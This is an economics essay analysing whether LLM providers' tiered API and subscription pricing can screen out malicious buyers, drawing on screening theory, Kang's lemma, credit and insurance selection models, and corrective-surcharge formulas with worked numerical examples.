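# Can tiered API pricing screen out malicious users?

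## How AI access is priced, and what screening means

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks. Most customers want the models for ordinary work, but a few want them for fraud, breaking into computers or worse. The provider cannot see a customer's intent when it makes a sale. It can choose its prices, its usage limits and how capable a model it sells at each price. Economists have long known that customers' choices from a well-designed price list reveal things the seller cannot observe, such as how much the product is worth to them. The question is whether a price list could do the same for intent, so that honest customers buy and malicious ones stay away.

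### What is on the price list

Businesses and software developers mostly buy through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which the customer's own program sends requests to the model. They pay by the token, a small fragment of text; an average web page comes to about 2,500 tokens, by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Anthropic charges separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model produces. These were its main prices in late 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

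| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 |
| Fable 5.2, batch (requests that can wait) | 4 | 20 |
| Fable 5.2, fast (up to 2.5 times the speed) | 16 | 80 |

A job with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs a little over a cent on Haiku 5.5, 50 cents on Opus 5.5 and a dollar on Fable 5.2. Anthropic also places API customers in usage tiers (Start, Build and Scale) that limit how many requests they can make. The price per token is the same in all three, though large customers can negotiate discounts.

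Individuals mostly buy subscriptions, which let them use the models up to a limit for a flat monthly fee. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025), which the consultancy updated on 3 December 2026, lists Anthropic's Pro plan at $20 a month, Max at $100 and Ultra at $200, alongside a free plan. OpenAI offers more plans. When it launched Go, it charged $8 a month for that plan and $20 for Plus, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500. The more expensive Pro plans allow more use, and only the $500 plan includes the "Ultrafast" versions of the models.

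A two-part tariff combines the two methods. The customer pays a fixed fee and then a price for each unit. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that resells other companies' models, uses a similar scheme. Its subscribers get a monthly allowance and can exceed it by paying a fixed price for each extra request.

For screening purposes, each of these options is a tier, meaning a price together with a usage limit, a capability level and any conditions the seller attaches.

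### Screening with two customers

Suppose a provider offers a basic tier and an advanced tier, and serving either costs it nothing. A light user would pay at most 20 dollars a month for the basic tier and 30 for the advanced one. A heavy user would pay up to 35 for basic and 100 for advanced. These maximums are the users' willingness to pay, or valuations. A buyer's type is what he knows about himself that the seller does not, which here is whether he is a light or heavy user.

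A provider that could tell light users from heavy users would sell both the advanced tier, charge the light user 30 and the heavy user 100, and collect 130. If it could not tell them apart, the heavy user would ask for the price of 30, since it buys the same product, and keep the other 70. The provider would then collect only 60.

So the provider has to make the cheap option worse. It offers the light user only the basic tier, at 20, the most the light user will pay for it. The heavy user would gain 35 − 20 = 15 by buying basic, so the provider must leave him at least that gain on the advanced tier, which it can therefore price no higher than 100 − 15 = 85. At prices of 20 and 85, the light user takes basic, since he would lose 55 on advanced. The heavy user is indifferent between the tiers, and economists assume by convention that an indifferent buyer takes the option meant for him (at 84.99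 he would strictly prefer advanced). The provider collects 105.

The 15 that the heavy user keeps is the information rent, the amount the provider gives up because it cannot see who is who. Offering a menu on which different types choose different options is screening, and a menu has to meet two kinds of condition for it to work:

- Incentive compatibility: each type prefers the option meant for it to every other option. This is what holds the advanced price down to 85.
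- The participation constraint: each type does at least as well by buying as by staying out. This is what holds the basic price down to 20.

To separate users, tiered pricing also requires that the type that values the product more values an upgrade more, a property economists call single crossing. Moving from basic to advanced is worth 10 to the light user and 65 to the heavy user, so any price gap between 10 and 65 makes them choose differently, and the provider picks the widest. If the heavy user instead valued the tiers at 35 and 40, the upgrade would be worth only 5 to him. No price gap would then make him upgrade while the light user stayed on basic, because the gap would have to be at most 5 for the heavy user and at least 10 for the light user.

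Even when a separating menu exists, it may not be the most profitable choice. If a share *h* of customers are heavy users, the menu earns 20 + 65*h* per customer. Selling only the advanced tier at 100 loses the light users and earns 100*h*, which is more than the menu earns when *h* is above 4/7. Selling the advanced tier to everyone at 30 is better than the menu when *h* is below 2/13. A profit-seeking provider therefore screens only when *h* is between these two values. Light users then get a worse product, although the better one would cost nothing to supply. Upgrading them would bring in another 10 from each, but it would raise each heavy user's rent from 15 to 70.

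### From two customers to a market for tokens

Mussa and Rosen solved this problem for a whole range of buyer types in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978), where the seller offers different qualities. Maskin and Riley solved it for different quantities in *Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (1984). As in the two-type example, the buyer who values the product most gets the efficient amount, other buyers get less than is efficient for them, and the seller may turn away those who value it least.

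Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) applied the theory to AI in *The Economics of Large Language Models*. They assume a single seller that maximises profit. Each buyer has many tasks and values accuracy differently on each. Accuracy rises, with diminishing returns, as more input and output tokens are used on a task and as more tokens are used for fine-tuning, which means further training of the model on the buyer's own data. Every token costs the seller a constant amount. The seller knows how types are distributed in the population but not the type of any one buyer. In the version closest to real price lists, the seller can set only the total number of tokens it sells, and the buyer chooses how to divide them among tasks.

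A type in this model is an entire profile of values, one for each task, and screening problems of that kind are usually intractable. Bergemann and colleagues get round this by assuming a particular formula for accuracy, the Cobb-Douglas form *x*^α *y*^β (*b* + *z*)^γ, where *x*, *y* and *z* are input, output and fine-tuning tokens and *b* is the quality of the untuned model. The whole profile then collapses into one number:

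θ = ( ∫ *w*ᵢ^(1/(1−α−β)) d*i* )^(1−α−β)

Here *w*ᵢ is the value of task *i*. With α and β both at one quarter, a buyer who values a quarter of all tasks at 1 and the rest at 0 has θ = ½, and so does a buyer who values every task at ½. They use their tokens differently, but they want the same total, pick the same tier and pay the same price.

This leaves the Mussa-Rosen problem with θ as the type. The seller values a sale to type θ at the "virtual" value φ(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ), which is lower than θ. Here *F* is the share of buyers at or below θ and *f* is the density there. The subtracted term plays the same role as the heavy user's 15, because giving type θ a little more forces the seller to leave more rent to every higher type. The seller expands each type's purchase until φ(θ) equals the marginal cost of quality, and sells nothing to types whose virtual value is below zero.

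Bergemann and colleagues then show that a menu of two-part tariffs delivers this outcome. Each tier has an upfront fee and a price per token, and the price per token equals cost multiplied by a markup of θ/φ(θ). In their worked example a token costs 1/8, and buyers differ uniformly both in the value of a task and in the number of tasks they have. The seller turns away everyone with θ below ⅓, which comes to five ninths of potential buyers. Working through their formulas for three of the remaining types gives:

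| Buyer's θ | Markup | Price per token | Upfront fee | Tokens bought | Total paid | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2.00 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.417 |
| ⅔ | 1.33 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.708 | 47 | 6.583 | 0.140 |

The heaviest user pays the largest fee and the largest total, and gets tokens at cost.

In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the markup on a token falls as θ rises whenever the distribution of types has a monotone hazard rate, a regularity that most textbook distributions share. This conflicts with the phrase "higher markups for more intensive users" in their abstract, which they kept in the conference version of July 2025. In the example, total payment including the fee also falls relative to cost, from 3.3 times cost for the buyer at ½ to 1.1 times cost for the buyer at 1. Only the seller's absolute profit per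 buyer rises, from about 0.15 to 0.71. The model therefore doesn't support the hope that ordinary profit-seeking already makes heavy use expensive at the margin and so discourages large-scale abuse.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's retitled paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), revised in March 2026, no longer makes the claim about markups in its abstract. The abstract instead emphasizes committed-spend contracts, under which the buyer pays for a budget and then spends it on tokens priced at marginal cost. In the example above, the buyer at ½ would pay 0.208 for a budget of 0.0625, and the buyer at 1 would pay 6.583 for a budget of 5.875. Each buyer purchases and pays the same as under the two-part tariffs, but the seller's margin comes entirely from the price of the budget. *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services* (2025), a study of contracts for rented computing, similarly shows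 that a seller can turn any two-part tariff into a contract with a minimum spend by folding the upfront payment into the price schedule.

### How well the theory fits

Subscriptions fit the screening model well. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin compares Anthropic's plans to token budgets, because every paid plan gave access to the same family of models and the more expensive ones bought more computing. OpenAI's plans screen on capability as well as quantity. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) extends the analysis to speed, with buyers who differ in how much they mind waiting. Its tiers resemble the batch and fast options on Anthropic's price list.

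API prices fit the model less well, because a profit-maximising monopolist in it would not charge a constant price per token with no fee. Smolin's explanation is that providers are not yet maximising profit. A company that wants growth might price tokens at marginal cost, which maximises the total value that buyers and seller create together, and he notes that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by around 90% in 16 months. Prices at the top of the range have kept falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a cut from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40 between one version and the next. This is only weak evidence of pricing at marginal cost, because a constant price can be well above cost and a price cut does not reveal the remaining margin. Smolin also says API pricing has no volume discounts, which is true of Anthropic's published prices but not of the deals it negotiates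 with large customers.

Competition also changes the menu. In conference slides from autumn 2025, Bergemann and colleagues add rival suppliers who sell, at marginal cost, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. If fine-tuning does not improve the rival model, buyers with low θ choose it. Buyers in the middle stay with the leading company, but only because it sells them enough that adding the rival model isn't worthwhile. Buyers at the top buy what they would have bought from a monopolist. The leading company therefore has the least power to set prices for buyers who find the open-weight model nearly good enough.

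### The trait these menus leave out

Bergemann and colleagues also calculate how much the seller would gain if it could set terms for how buyers spread tokens over tasks, for instance by capping the number of tasks. In the uniform example, a seller without that power earns only around 10% less profit, so a provider that cares only about revenue has little reason to find out what its customers are doing.

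Misuse gives a provider a different reason to screen buyers. In these models, a buyer's type describes how much his tasks are worth, how many he has, and how urgent they are. A malicious buyer also has a second hidden trait, the harm his use does to other people, which affects neither what he pays nor the provider's costs. If one of the two buyers with θ = ½ answers customers' emails and the other writes fraudulent ones, they still choose the same tier at the same price. Anthropic does not rely on price to keep its strongest hacking capabilities from malicious users. Security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, and fast use of that model costs the same $16 and $80 as fast use of Fable 5.2. A price can affect harm only through willingness to pay, so its usefulness depends on how harm and willingness to pay are correlated.

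## Theory: which malicious buyers a price can exclude

If a buyer's payoff doesn't depend on the harm he does, no price schedule can make his purchases depend on that harm. Zi Yang Kang proves this as Lemma 1 in two papers on goods whose use affects third parties. Kang (2024), *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, covers buyers who differ only in how strong their demand is. Kang (2026), *Prices vs. Quantities*, covers buyers who differ in several ways, such as how much they value the first units and how fast further units lose value. The examples in these papers are vaccines, guns and driving, but the proof works for any good.

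### Why buyers with the same valuation buy the same tier

Each buyer in the model knows two things about himself: θ, which fixes how much he values the product, and ξ, the harm he does per unit of use. If he buys quantity *q*, he pays *T*(*q*). The schedule *T* can take any form, including flat fees, bulk discounts, surcharges on heavy use, or an infinite price beyond some limit. His payoff is

*u*(*q*, θ) − *T*(*q*) − *E*

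where *E* is the harm from everybody's use taken together. In a large market his own purchase makes no noticeable difference to *E*, so he simply picks the *q* that makes *u*(*q*, θ) − *T*(*q*) largest. His own ξ doesn't appear in that expression. An honest buyer and a malicious one with the same θ therefore face the same problem.

The only remaining step in the proof is to handle ties. If both buyers were indifferent between two tiers, the honest one might choose one tier and the malicious one the other. Kang rules this out for all but a negligible share of buyers, as follows.

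1. Take two buyers with any levels of harm, one keener than the other (θ > θ′). The keener one buys *q* and pays *t*, and the other buys *q*′ and pays *t*′. Neither would rather have the other's deal, so *u*(*q*, θ) − *t* ≥ *u*(*q*′, θ) − *t*′ and *u*(*q*′, θ′) − *t*′ ≥ *u*(*q*, θ′) − *t*.
2. Add the two inequalities. The payments cancel, which leaves *u*(*q*, θ) − *u*(*q*′, θ) ≥ *u*(*q*, θ′) − *u*(*q*′, θ′).
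3. By single crossing, an upgrade is worth more to the keener buyer. If *q* were smaller than *q*′, that would contradict the inequality in step 2. So the keener buyer buys at least as much as the other, whichever of them does more harm.
4. Now fix a valuation θ and consider everyone who has it, harmless or harmful. By step 3, each of them buys at least as much as people who are slightly less keen and at most as much as people who are slightly keener. As these neighbours get closer to θ, their purchases close in on a single quantity, except at a valuation where purchases jump from one tier to the next. When valuations vary continuously, the share of buyers who sit exactly on a jump is zero.

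So almost everyone with the same θ buys the same quantity, and pays the same for it.

Ties can matter if many buyers have the same valuations. In the earlier example with a basic and an advanced tier, every heavy user was indifferent between the two at the chosen prices, so honest heavy users could in principle have chosen one tier and malicious heavy users the other. But they would have no reason to split that way, and changing either price by one cent would break the tie.

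Asking buyers about their intentions doesn't help if the seller can't check the answers, because everybody would give whichever answer earned better terms. The lemma also holds whether or not buyers know how much harm they do.

Two buyers have "the same valuation" only if they would pay the same amount for every tier on the menu. Suppose an honest and a malicious buyer would each pay 20 for a basic model, but a version that is better at breaking into computers is worth an extra 10 to the honest buyer and an extra 60 to the malicious one. A seller who charges 40 extra for the upgrade will sell it only to the malicious buyer. Sellers can use a menu to separate the two groups by any difference in what they want, but not by a difference in intent that doesn't affect what they want.

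Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, had already found a more general limit, which Kang cites as related to his lemma. An efficient scheme exists only if each person's private information affects their own payoff in a way that matches its effect on society, which they call a congruence condition. A malicious buyer's knowledge of the harm he will do fails this condition because it matters greatly to everyone else's payoff but doesn't affect his own.

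### One price and three groups of malicious buyers

How much a price can achieve therefore depends on the overlap, the range of valuations that contains both honest and malicious buyers. Suppose a provider sells a single tier that costs nothing to supply. There are 1,000 honest buyers, with valuations spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 10 malicious buyers, who would each do 3,000 of harm. Welfare is the value honest buyers get minus the harm. It excludes the malicious buyers' gains, and it excludes payments because they only move money from buyer to seller.

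If the tier is free, everyone takes it. Honest buyers get 50,000 of value and the harm is 30,000, so welfare is 20,000. The effect of a price depends on how much the malicious buyers would pay. The table compares three cases, in which their valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 20 ("low"), from 0 to 100 like those of the honest buyers ("matched"), or from 80 to 200 ("keen").

| Price | Honest buyers left | Value to them | Welfare, low | Welfare, matched | Welfare, keen |
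|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 800 | 48,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 | 18,000 |
| 30 | 700 | 45,500 | 45,500 | 24,500 | 15,500 |
| 50 | 500 | 37,500 | 37,500 | 22,500 | 7,500 |
| 80 | 200 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 | −12,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −25,000 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When malicious buyers place a low value on the product, a price of 20 raises welfare from 20,000 to 48,000. It excludes all ten malicious buyers along with 200 honest ones, but those 200 valued the product at only 10 on average.

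When honest and malicious buyers have the same distribution of valuations, every price removes the same share of both groups. A price of 30 removes 30% of each, so the proportion of malicious customers doesn't change. The price still helps a little, because the honest buyers who leave are those who value access least, while the malicious buyers who leave would have done as much harm as those who stay. The best result achievable with any price is 24,500.

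When the malicious buyers are keen, a price of 80 excludes 800 honest buyers and no malicious ones. The malicious share of customers rises from 1% to 4.8%, and society's gain of 20,000 becomes a loss of 12,000. Charging any price below 200 is worse than giving the product away. If each malicious buyer did more than 5,000 of harm, free access would leave society worse off than no access, and the best price would be 200, which amounts to a ban because nobody would buy.

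The best price in each case depends on who leaves when the price rises slightly. A rise of 1 drives out ten honest buyers who each valued the product at roughly the price *p*, a loss of 10*p*. When malicious valuations are low, it also drives out half a malicious buyer on average, which prevents 1,500 of harm. That exceeds 10*p* at any price below 150, so the provider should keep raising the price until no malicious buyers are left, at 20. When malicious valuations match honest ones, a rise of 1 drives out a tenth of a malicious buyer on average, which prevents 300 of harm, so the provider should stop at 30, where the loss is also 300. When malicious buyers are keen, a rise prevents no harm until the price reaches 80. Between 80 and 100, each rise of 1 prevents 250 of harm, but honest buyers lose at least 800. Above 100, no honest buyers are left, so further rises only prevent harm.

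Pricing works poorly in the keen case partly because no honest buyer would pay as much as the keenest malicious buyers. If we add 100 companies that would each pay 1,000, a price of 200 excludes every malicious buyer and keeps all the companies, which together value access at 100,000. But it also excludes the 1,000 smaller honest buyers, who lose 50,000 of value, so it beats free access only if it prevents more than 50,000 of harm. Ten malicious buyers who each do 3,000 of harm would do 30,000 in total, so free access is still better in that case.

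The provider can't tell from its sales which situation it is in, because there are so few malicious buyers that the demand curves are almost the same. At a price of 50, which is close to the revenue-maximising price in all three situations, revenue is 25,000 if malicious buyers' valuations are low, 25,250 if they match legitimate buyers' and 25,500 if they are high. Welfare at that price is 37,500, 22,500 and 7,500 respectively.

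### Why a higher price can worsen the pool

Banks face a problem much like the keen case. In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) asked why banks turn some borrowers away instead of raising the interest rate until demand for loans falls to match supply. In their model, the bank can't tell safe projects from risky ones with the same average return. A borrower keeps the profits if his project succeeds, but if it fails he repays only what he has and the bank bears part of the loss. Borrowing is therefore most attractive to those with risky projects, and as the rate rises, the safest remaining borrowers drop out first.

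Suppose every loan is for 100. A safe project returns 120 for certain, and a risky one returns 240 half the time and nothing otherwise. Safe borrowers will accept interest of up to 20%, and risky ones will accept up to 140%. If 90 of every 100 applicants are safe, a bank that charges 20% gets back an average of 114 per loan. At 21%, the safe borrowers leave and the average falls to 60.50. Stiglitz and Weiss conclude that a bank may refuse someone who offers more than the going rate, because people who make such offers are worse risks on average. Asking for more collateral can also backfire, because borrowers who can post a lot of it tend to be wealthier, and in their model wealthier borrowers choose riskier projects.

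The bank has its own reason to stop raising the interest rate, because it bears the cost of defaults, but the harm done by an AI provider's malicious customers falls mostly on other people. When malicious buyers are keen, the provider's revenue keeps rising until the price reaches about 50, even though each increase up to that point lowers welfare.

Stiglitz and Weiss also find that a higher interest rate makes each borrower prefer riskier projects, because he pays the interest in full only if the project succeeds. A flat access fee has no such effect, because the buyer pays it whatever he does with the model. A price per token might have a similar effect, because it favours whichever use earns the most per token, which may not be an honest one.

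Insurance has the same structure. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) explains that insurance is a "selection market" because a person's risk affects both what he will pay and what he will cost the insurer. In most other markets, the cost of serving a customer is unrelated to how much he wants the product. Selection is adverse when the people who will pay the most for a policy are also the most expensive to insure, and advantageous when they are the cheapest.

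The same distinction applies to AI access, with harm to others replacing the insurer's cost. Selection is positive if buyers who value access more do more harm, as when the malicious buyers described above value it highly. Selection is negative if buyers who value access more do less harm, as when malicious buyers value it little.

Einav and Finkelstein also describe how adverse selection can destroy a market when an insurer naively sets each year's price at the previous year's average cost. Something similar would happen to an AI provider with keen malicious buyers if the law made the provider pay for the harm and it split the bill evenly among its customers. The average harm per customer starts at about 30, so the provider charges 30. Some honest buyers leave, and the same bill is split among fewer customers. The price rises to 42, then 51, 60, 73 and 107, by which point every honest customer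 has left. If the malicious buyers' valuations matched the honest buyers', the price would stay at about 30, because the average harm per customer would not change.

Economists can't settle the direction of selection by theory alone. The original insurance models allowed only for adverse selection, but researchers later found the opposite in some real markets. Einav and Finkelstein cite work on long-term care insurance, where cautious people were more likely to buy a policy and less likely to enter a nursing home. In supplementary health insurance for older Americans, people with higher cognitive ability tended to buy more cover and cost insurers less. Other markets showed adverse selection or no clear pattern.

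An AI provider could adapt the usual test from this literature, which takes customers offered the same prices and compares the average cost of those who chose more cover with that of those who chose less. The provider would compare misuse per customer on expensive and cheap tiers. A higher rate on the expensive tier could mean that malicious people choose that tier, or only that a better model lets the same people do more damage, which corresponds to moral hazard in insurance. A lower rate would be more informative, because it would point to negative selection despite the better model. Either way, the provider would count only the misuse it detects, much as insurers see the claims people file and not all the losses they suffer.

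Insurance customers usually choose one policy from one company, whereas API customers can buy tokens from several providers at a constant price per token. *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) extends the framework to markets with linear prices and non-exclusive contracts, and finds that the framework's lessons hold essentially unchanged. The paper also covers competition over two tiers. Einav and Finkelstein report in *Empirical Analyses of Selection and Welfare in Insurance Markets* that researchers have applied the same framework to credit.

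### When keener buyers do more harm

The simplest reason to expect positive selection is that many malicious buyers profit from the damage they do. A fraudster who expects to steal more will pay more for a tool that helps him. Suppose malicious buyers' valuations match honest buyers', from 0 to 100, but each malicious buyer's valuation is now one sixtieth of the harm he does. Harm then ranges from 0 to 6,000 per person and still totals 30,000. A price of 30 removes 30% of the malicious buyers as before, but these are the least harmful ones and do only 9% of the harm. The price prevents 2,700 of harm and costs honest buyers 4,500. Any price above zero now lowers welfare.

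If harm instead fell steadily from 6,000 for the malicious buyer willing to pay the least to zero for the one willing to pay the most, the best price would be 37.50 and welfare would be 31,250. The number of malicious buyers, their valuations and the total harm are the same in both versions. So a provider that knew how many malicious customers it had, and what they would pay, still wouldn't know whether to raise its price.

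Alternatives also push towards positive selection. A fraudster who could do almost as much with a free model will pay little for a better one, so a modest price keeps him out, but this prevents little harm because he carries on with the free model. A fraudster who can't manage without the better model will pay far more, and excluding him would prevent much more harm. The relevant harm is what access adds, and people who profit from damage tend to be willing to pay more for access when it adds more harm.

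Some buyers want the damage itself, perhaps out of ideology or revenge. Economists model this by adding a term to the buyer's payoff. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011), a study of online ratings, defines a malicious client as one who gets an extra payoff β from outside the system for reporting negative feedback. The same approach works for AI access. If a buyer keeps a share *s* of the harm *h* as profit and values each unit of harm at β, access is worth (*s* + β)*h* to him. A buyer who makes no money but would pay 5 cents to cause a dollar of damage values 3,000 dollars of harm at 150 dollars. That is more than any of the 1,000 honest buyers would pay, since their valuations range from 0 to 100 dollars.

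Harm now enters the payoff of a buyer who wants to do damage, but only by raising what he will pay for access. An honest buyer with the same valuation still makes the same choice, so price cannot separate the two. The price that would keep the malicious buyer out is (*s* + β)*h*, which is highest for the people who would do the most harm.

*On The Robustness of Price-Anticipating Kelly Mechanism* (2016) studies a malicious agent who bids against benign ones for space on a social network's timeline. The malicious agent stays out only if the minimum valuation in the contest is above a threshold.

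Selling scarce access to the highest bidder would be especially risky. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on online advertising, points out that an auction that gives an item to whoever values it most can do unlimited harm, because the bids don't reflect the damage to outsiders. If the provider with keen malicious buyers auctioned only ten places, malicious buyers would win about eight.

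A malicious buyer may still have a low valuation, though, because his willingness to pay can't exceed the money he can raise. Someone who plans serious harm but can raise only $15 counts as a low-valuation buyer, and a price of $20 keeps him out. Valuations may also be low where abuse is a high-volume business with thin margins. A spammer, for example, earns very little per message, even if the total nuisance to others is large. So negative selection is possible, and determining which pattern dominates requires data on what malicious buyers gain and what they can afford.

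Both patterns are plausible in other markets. Kang's 2024 paper uses estimates from California vehicle inspections between 1998 and 2008, in which the drivers most sensitive to price also tended to pollute more per mile. A tax on driving therefore reduces the dirtier driving most. For guns, Kang considers the opposite possibility, that the people who want them most are also the most dangerous. If the danger is great enough, the best rule that treats all buyers alike is a ban.

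### What would break the lemma

Under the lemma, a provider can still change what a malicious buyer is willing to pay. If the model refuses most requests for help with fraud, access is worth less to a fraudster and about the same to everyone else. If safeguards lowered the keen buyers' valuations from 80–200 to 0–20, a price of 20 would be effective against the remaining misuse. The price would still sort buyers only by valuation, but valuation would be a better indicator of intent.

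The proof relies on the buyer's payment depending only on what he buys. If he also expects a penalty for what he does with it, he maximises *u*(*q*, θ) − *T*(*q*) − *r*(ξ), where *r*(ξ) is the expected penalty. Two buyers with the same valuation can then make different choices.

Parker and colleagues work this out for advertisers. Each bidder privately knows his value for an advertising slot and his effect on everyone else, and the auctioneer can learn that effect by auditing bidders afterwards. When the penalty applies to everyone who enters the auction, it affects who enters, but a version of Kang's result still holds because the bids of those who enter depend only on their values. When the penalty applies only to winners, it also changes the bids. In an auction where honest bidding is the best strategy, each bidder then bids his value for the slot minus the penalty he expects.

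Parker and colleagues show that if there are enough slots for everybody, the ideal penalty equals the harm done. Each bidder then enters only if his value is at least as large as the harm he causes. AI access is close to this case when the provider has spare computing power, because one customer's use doesn't stop another's. Keen malicious buyers would each expect to pay 3,000 for something worth at most 200 to them, so all ten would stay away. All 1,000 honest buyers could have the product free, and welfare would be 50,000. Under the best price, welfare reached 48,000, and only when malicious valuations were low.

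If the provider wants to exclude every harmful buyer, the expected penalty only has to exceed what access is worth to each of them, even if that is less than the harm they would cause. If access is worth at most 200 to any malicious buyer and the provider catches one in twenty, a fine of just over 4,000 has an expected cost above 200, which is enough to deter them all.

*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) also finds that timing matters. It shows that efficiency becomes possible in settings where earlier work had found it impossible, if participants see how the outcome affects them before final payments are made. In AI misuse, the people who see the damage are often victims who never signed a contract with the provider, so someone would have to trace the harm back to a customer.

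The credit result also depends on how entrepreneurs pay for their funding. *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995) notes that later work by Cho and by De Meza and Webb found that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs raise money by selling shares. A shareholder's return varies with how well the project does, whereas a lender gets no more than the agreed repayment.

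A penalty deters only a buyer who expects to pay it. Parker and colleagues assume that an audit reveals the true harm and triggers the penalty. If a provider can't detect the misuse, or can't reach the person behind the account, the expected penalty is close to zero and the purchase again depends only on how much the buyer values access. Someone who signs up under a false name with a stolen card may not expect to pay even the price. Similarly, the riskiest borrowers in Stiglitz and Weiss accept high interest because they doubt they will repay the loan.

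## Theory: the best price schedule when harm cannot be observed

Suppose a provider wants to maximise welfare, not profit, but cannot check or punish its customers and can only set prices and limits. Buyers with the same valuation will choose the same tier whatever harm they do, so no price schedule can achieve the ideal outcome. Some schedules come closer to it than others.

### The best uniform surcharge

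A provider that could observe harm would charge each buyer the cost of serving him plus the harm he does. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best alternative when everyone has to pay the same price per unit. He was writing about congested facilities, but his basic formula holds for any good if demand depends only on price. The price should exceed cost by a weighted average of the harm that buyers do, and each buyer's weight is how strongly his demand responds to the price:

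*t* = (*h*₁*r*₁ + *h*₂*r*₂ + …) / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …)

Here *t* is the surcharge, *h*ᵢ is the harm buyer *i* does per unit of use, and *r*ᵢ is the number of units he gives up when the price rises by a dollar.

Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, derives the formula from the effect of a small rise in the surcharge *t*. Each unit that buyer *i* gives up was worth its cost plus *t* to him. Giving it up saves the cost and avoids the harm *h*ᵢ, so society gains *h*ᵢ − *t*. The total gain over all buyers is (*h*₁ − *t*)*r*₁ + (*h*₂ − *t*)*r*₂ + …, which must be zero at the best surcharge. Solving for *t* gives the formula.

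In the overlap example, 1,000 honest buyers have valuations from 0 to 100, and 10 malicious buyers each cause 3,000 of harm. Each person either buys or doesn't, so a group's response is the number who leave when the price rises by 1. If malicious buyers' valuations are distributed like honest buyers', an average of 10 honest buyers and 0.1 malicious buyers leave, and the best surcharge is 3,000 × 0.1 / 10.1 = 29.70. This is slightly lower than the earlier answer of 30 because Diamond counts the malicious buyers' own gains as part of welfare.

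When the malicious buyers are keen, with valuations from 80 to 200, a price below 80 deters none of them. The formula therefore gives their harm no weight and sets the surcharge at zero, even if each of them does a million in harm. But the formula only compares small price changes, so the provider also has to check whether a price too high for anyone to pay would be better than free access.

The response to a higher price that matters is the fall in harm, which may be smaller than the fall in the provider's sales to malicious buyers. *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments* (Dávila and Walther, 2021) finds that when regulators can't control every activity perfectly, the best policy depends on "leakage elasticities", which describe how the imperfectly regulated activities respond to the policy. A fraudster who moves to another company's model and carries on as before should get almost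 no weight in Diamond's formula.

Crowding can further weaken the case for a surcharge. In an example from Struyven, one driver responds to tolls and the other to traffic. A toll keeps the first driver at home, and the second then drives more because the road is emptier. The best toll in this example is zero, even though each driver's use harms the other. An AI provider short of computing power could have the same problem if a surcharge drove away honest customers and the faster service attracted malicious ones.

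### A different price at each level of use

Diamond's formula is for a single price per unit. Kang's 2024 paper allows any price schedule and finds that the best one depends on how much harm each level of use predicts. At each level, the price of one more unit should equal its cost plus a surcharge, which is the average harm per unit done by the buyers who choose that level. The surcharge is the same at every level if harm is unrelated to how much buyers value the product. It rises with use if heavy users do more harm per unit, and falls if they do less.

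Suppose a provider has equal numbers of light, medium and heavy users, who would buy 10, 20 and 60 million tokens a month at cost. Each $1 surcharge per million tokens reduces every user's monthly demand by one million tokens. Malicious users do $10 of harm per million tokens, and they make up 5% of light users, 10% of medium users and 15% of heavy users. The average harm per million tokens is therefore $0.50, $1.00 and $1.50 in the three groups. The provider can match these averages by adding a surcharge per million tokens of $0.50 on a customer's first 15 million tokens each month, $1.00 on the next 25 million and $1.50 on the rest.

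This schedule improves welfare very little. Selling at cost loses 5.00 dollars of welfare per user per month compared with charging each user for the harm he does. The best uniform surcharge, 1.00, reduces the loss to 4.50, and the three-step schedule reduces it to 4.42. Misuse is three times as common among heavy users as among light ones, but most heavy users are still honest. The schedule charges these honest users for harm they don't do and charges malicious users far too little.

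Kang proves a general version of this. The loss under the best uniform surcharge corresponds to the variance of harm among buyers, with more weight on buyers who respond more to price. The best nonlinear schedule removes the loss from the part of this variance that usage explains, but not the rest. In his application to California drivers, switching from the best uniform tax on miles to the best nonlinear one reduced the remaining loss by an average of 9.5%. The reduction could well be smaller for AI, where a few malicious customers may be hard to distinguish from thousands of honest ones by how much they buy.

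If harm rises steeply enough with how much users value tokens, the best schedule caps the quantity anyone can buy. Suppose only heavy users do harm, averaging 45 dollars per million tokens. Given that average, medium users should ideally get 20 million tokens and heavy users 15 million. No price schedule can achieve this, because heavy users value tokens more and so always buy at least as much as medium users. The best schedule therefore gives both groups the same amount by capping purchases at 17.5 million tokens per user.

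### When a ban is best

A ban is a ceiling of zero, and Kang gives the exact condition under which it is the best policy. For a product that each customer either has or doesn't have, a ban is best if and only if the following holds for every valuation *x*:

*c* + E[ harm | valuation ≥ *x* ] ≥ E[ valuation | valuation ≥ *x* ]

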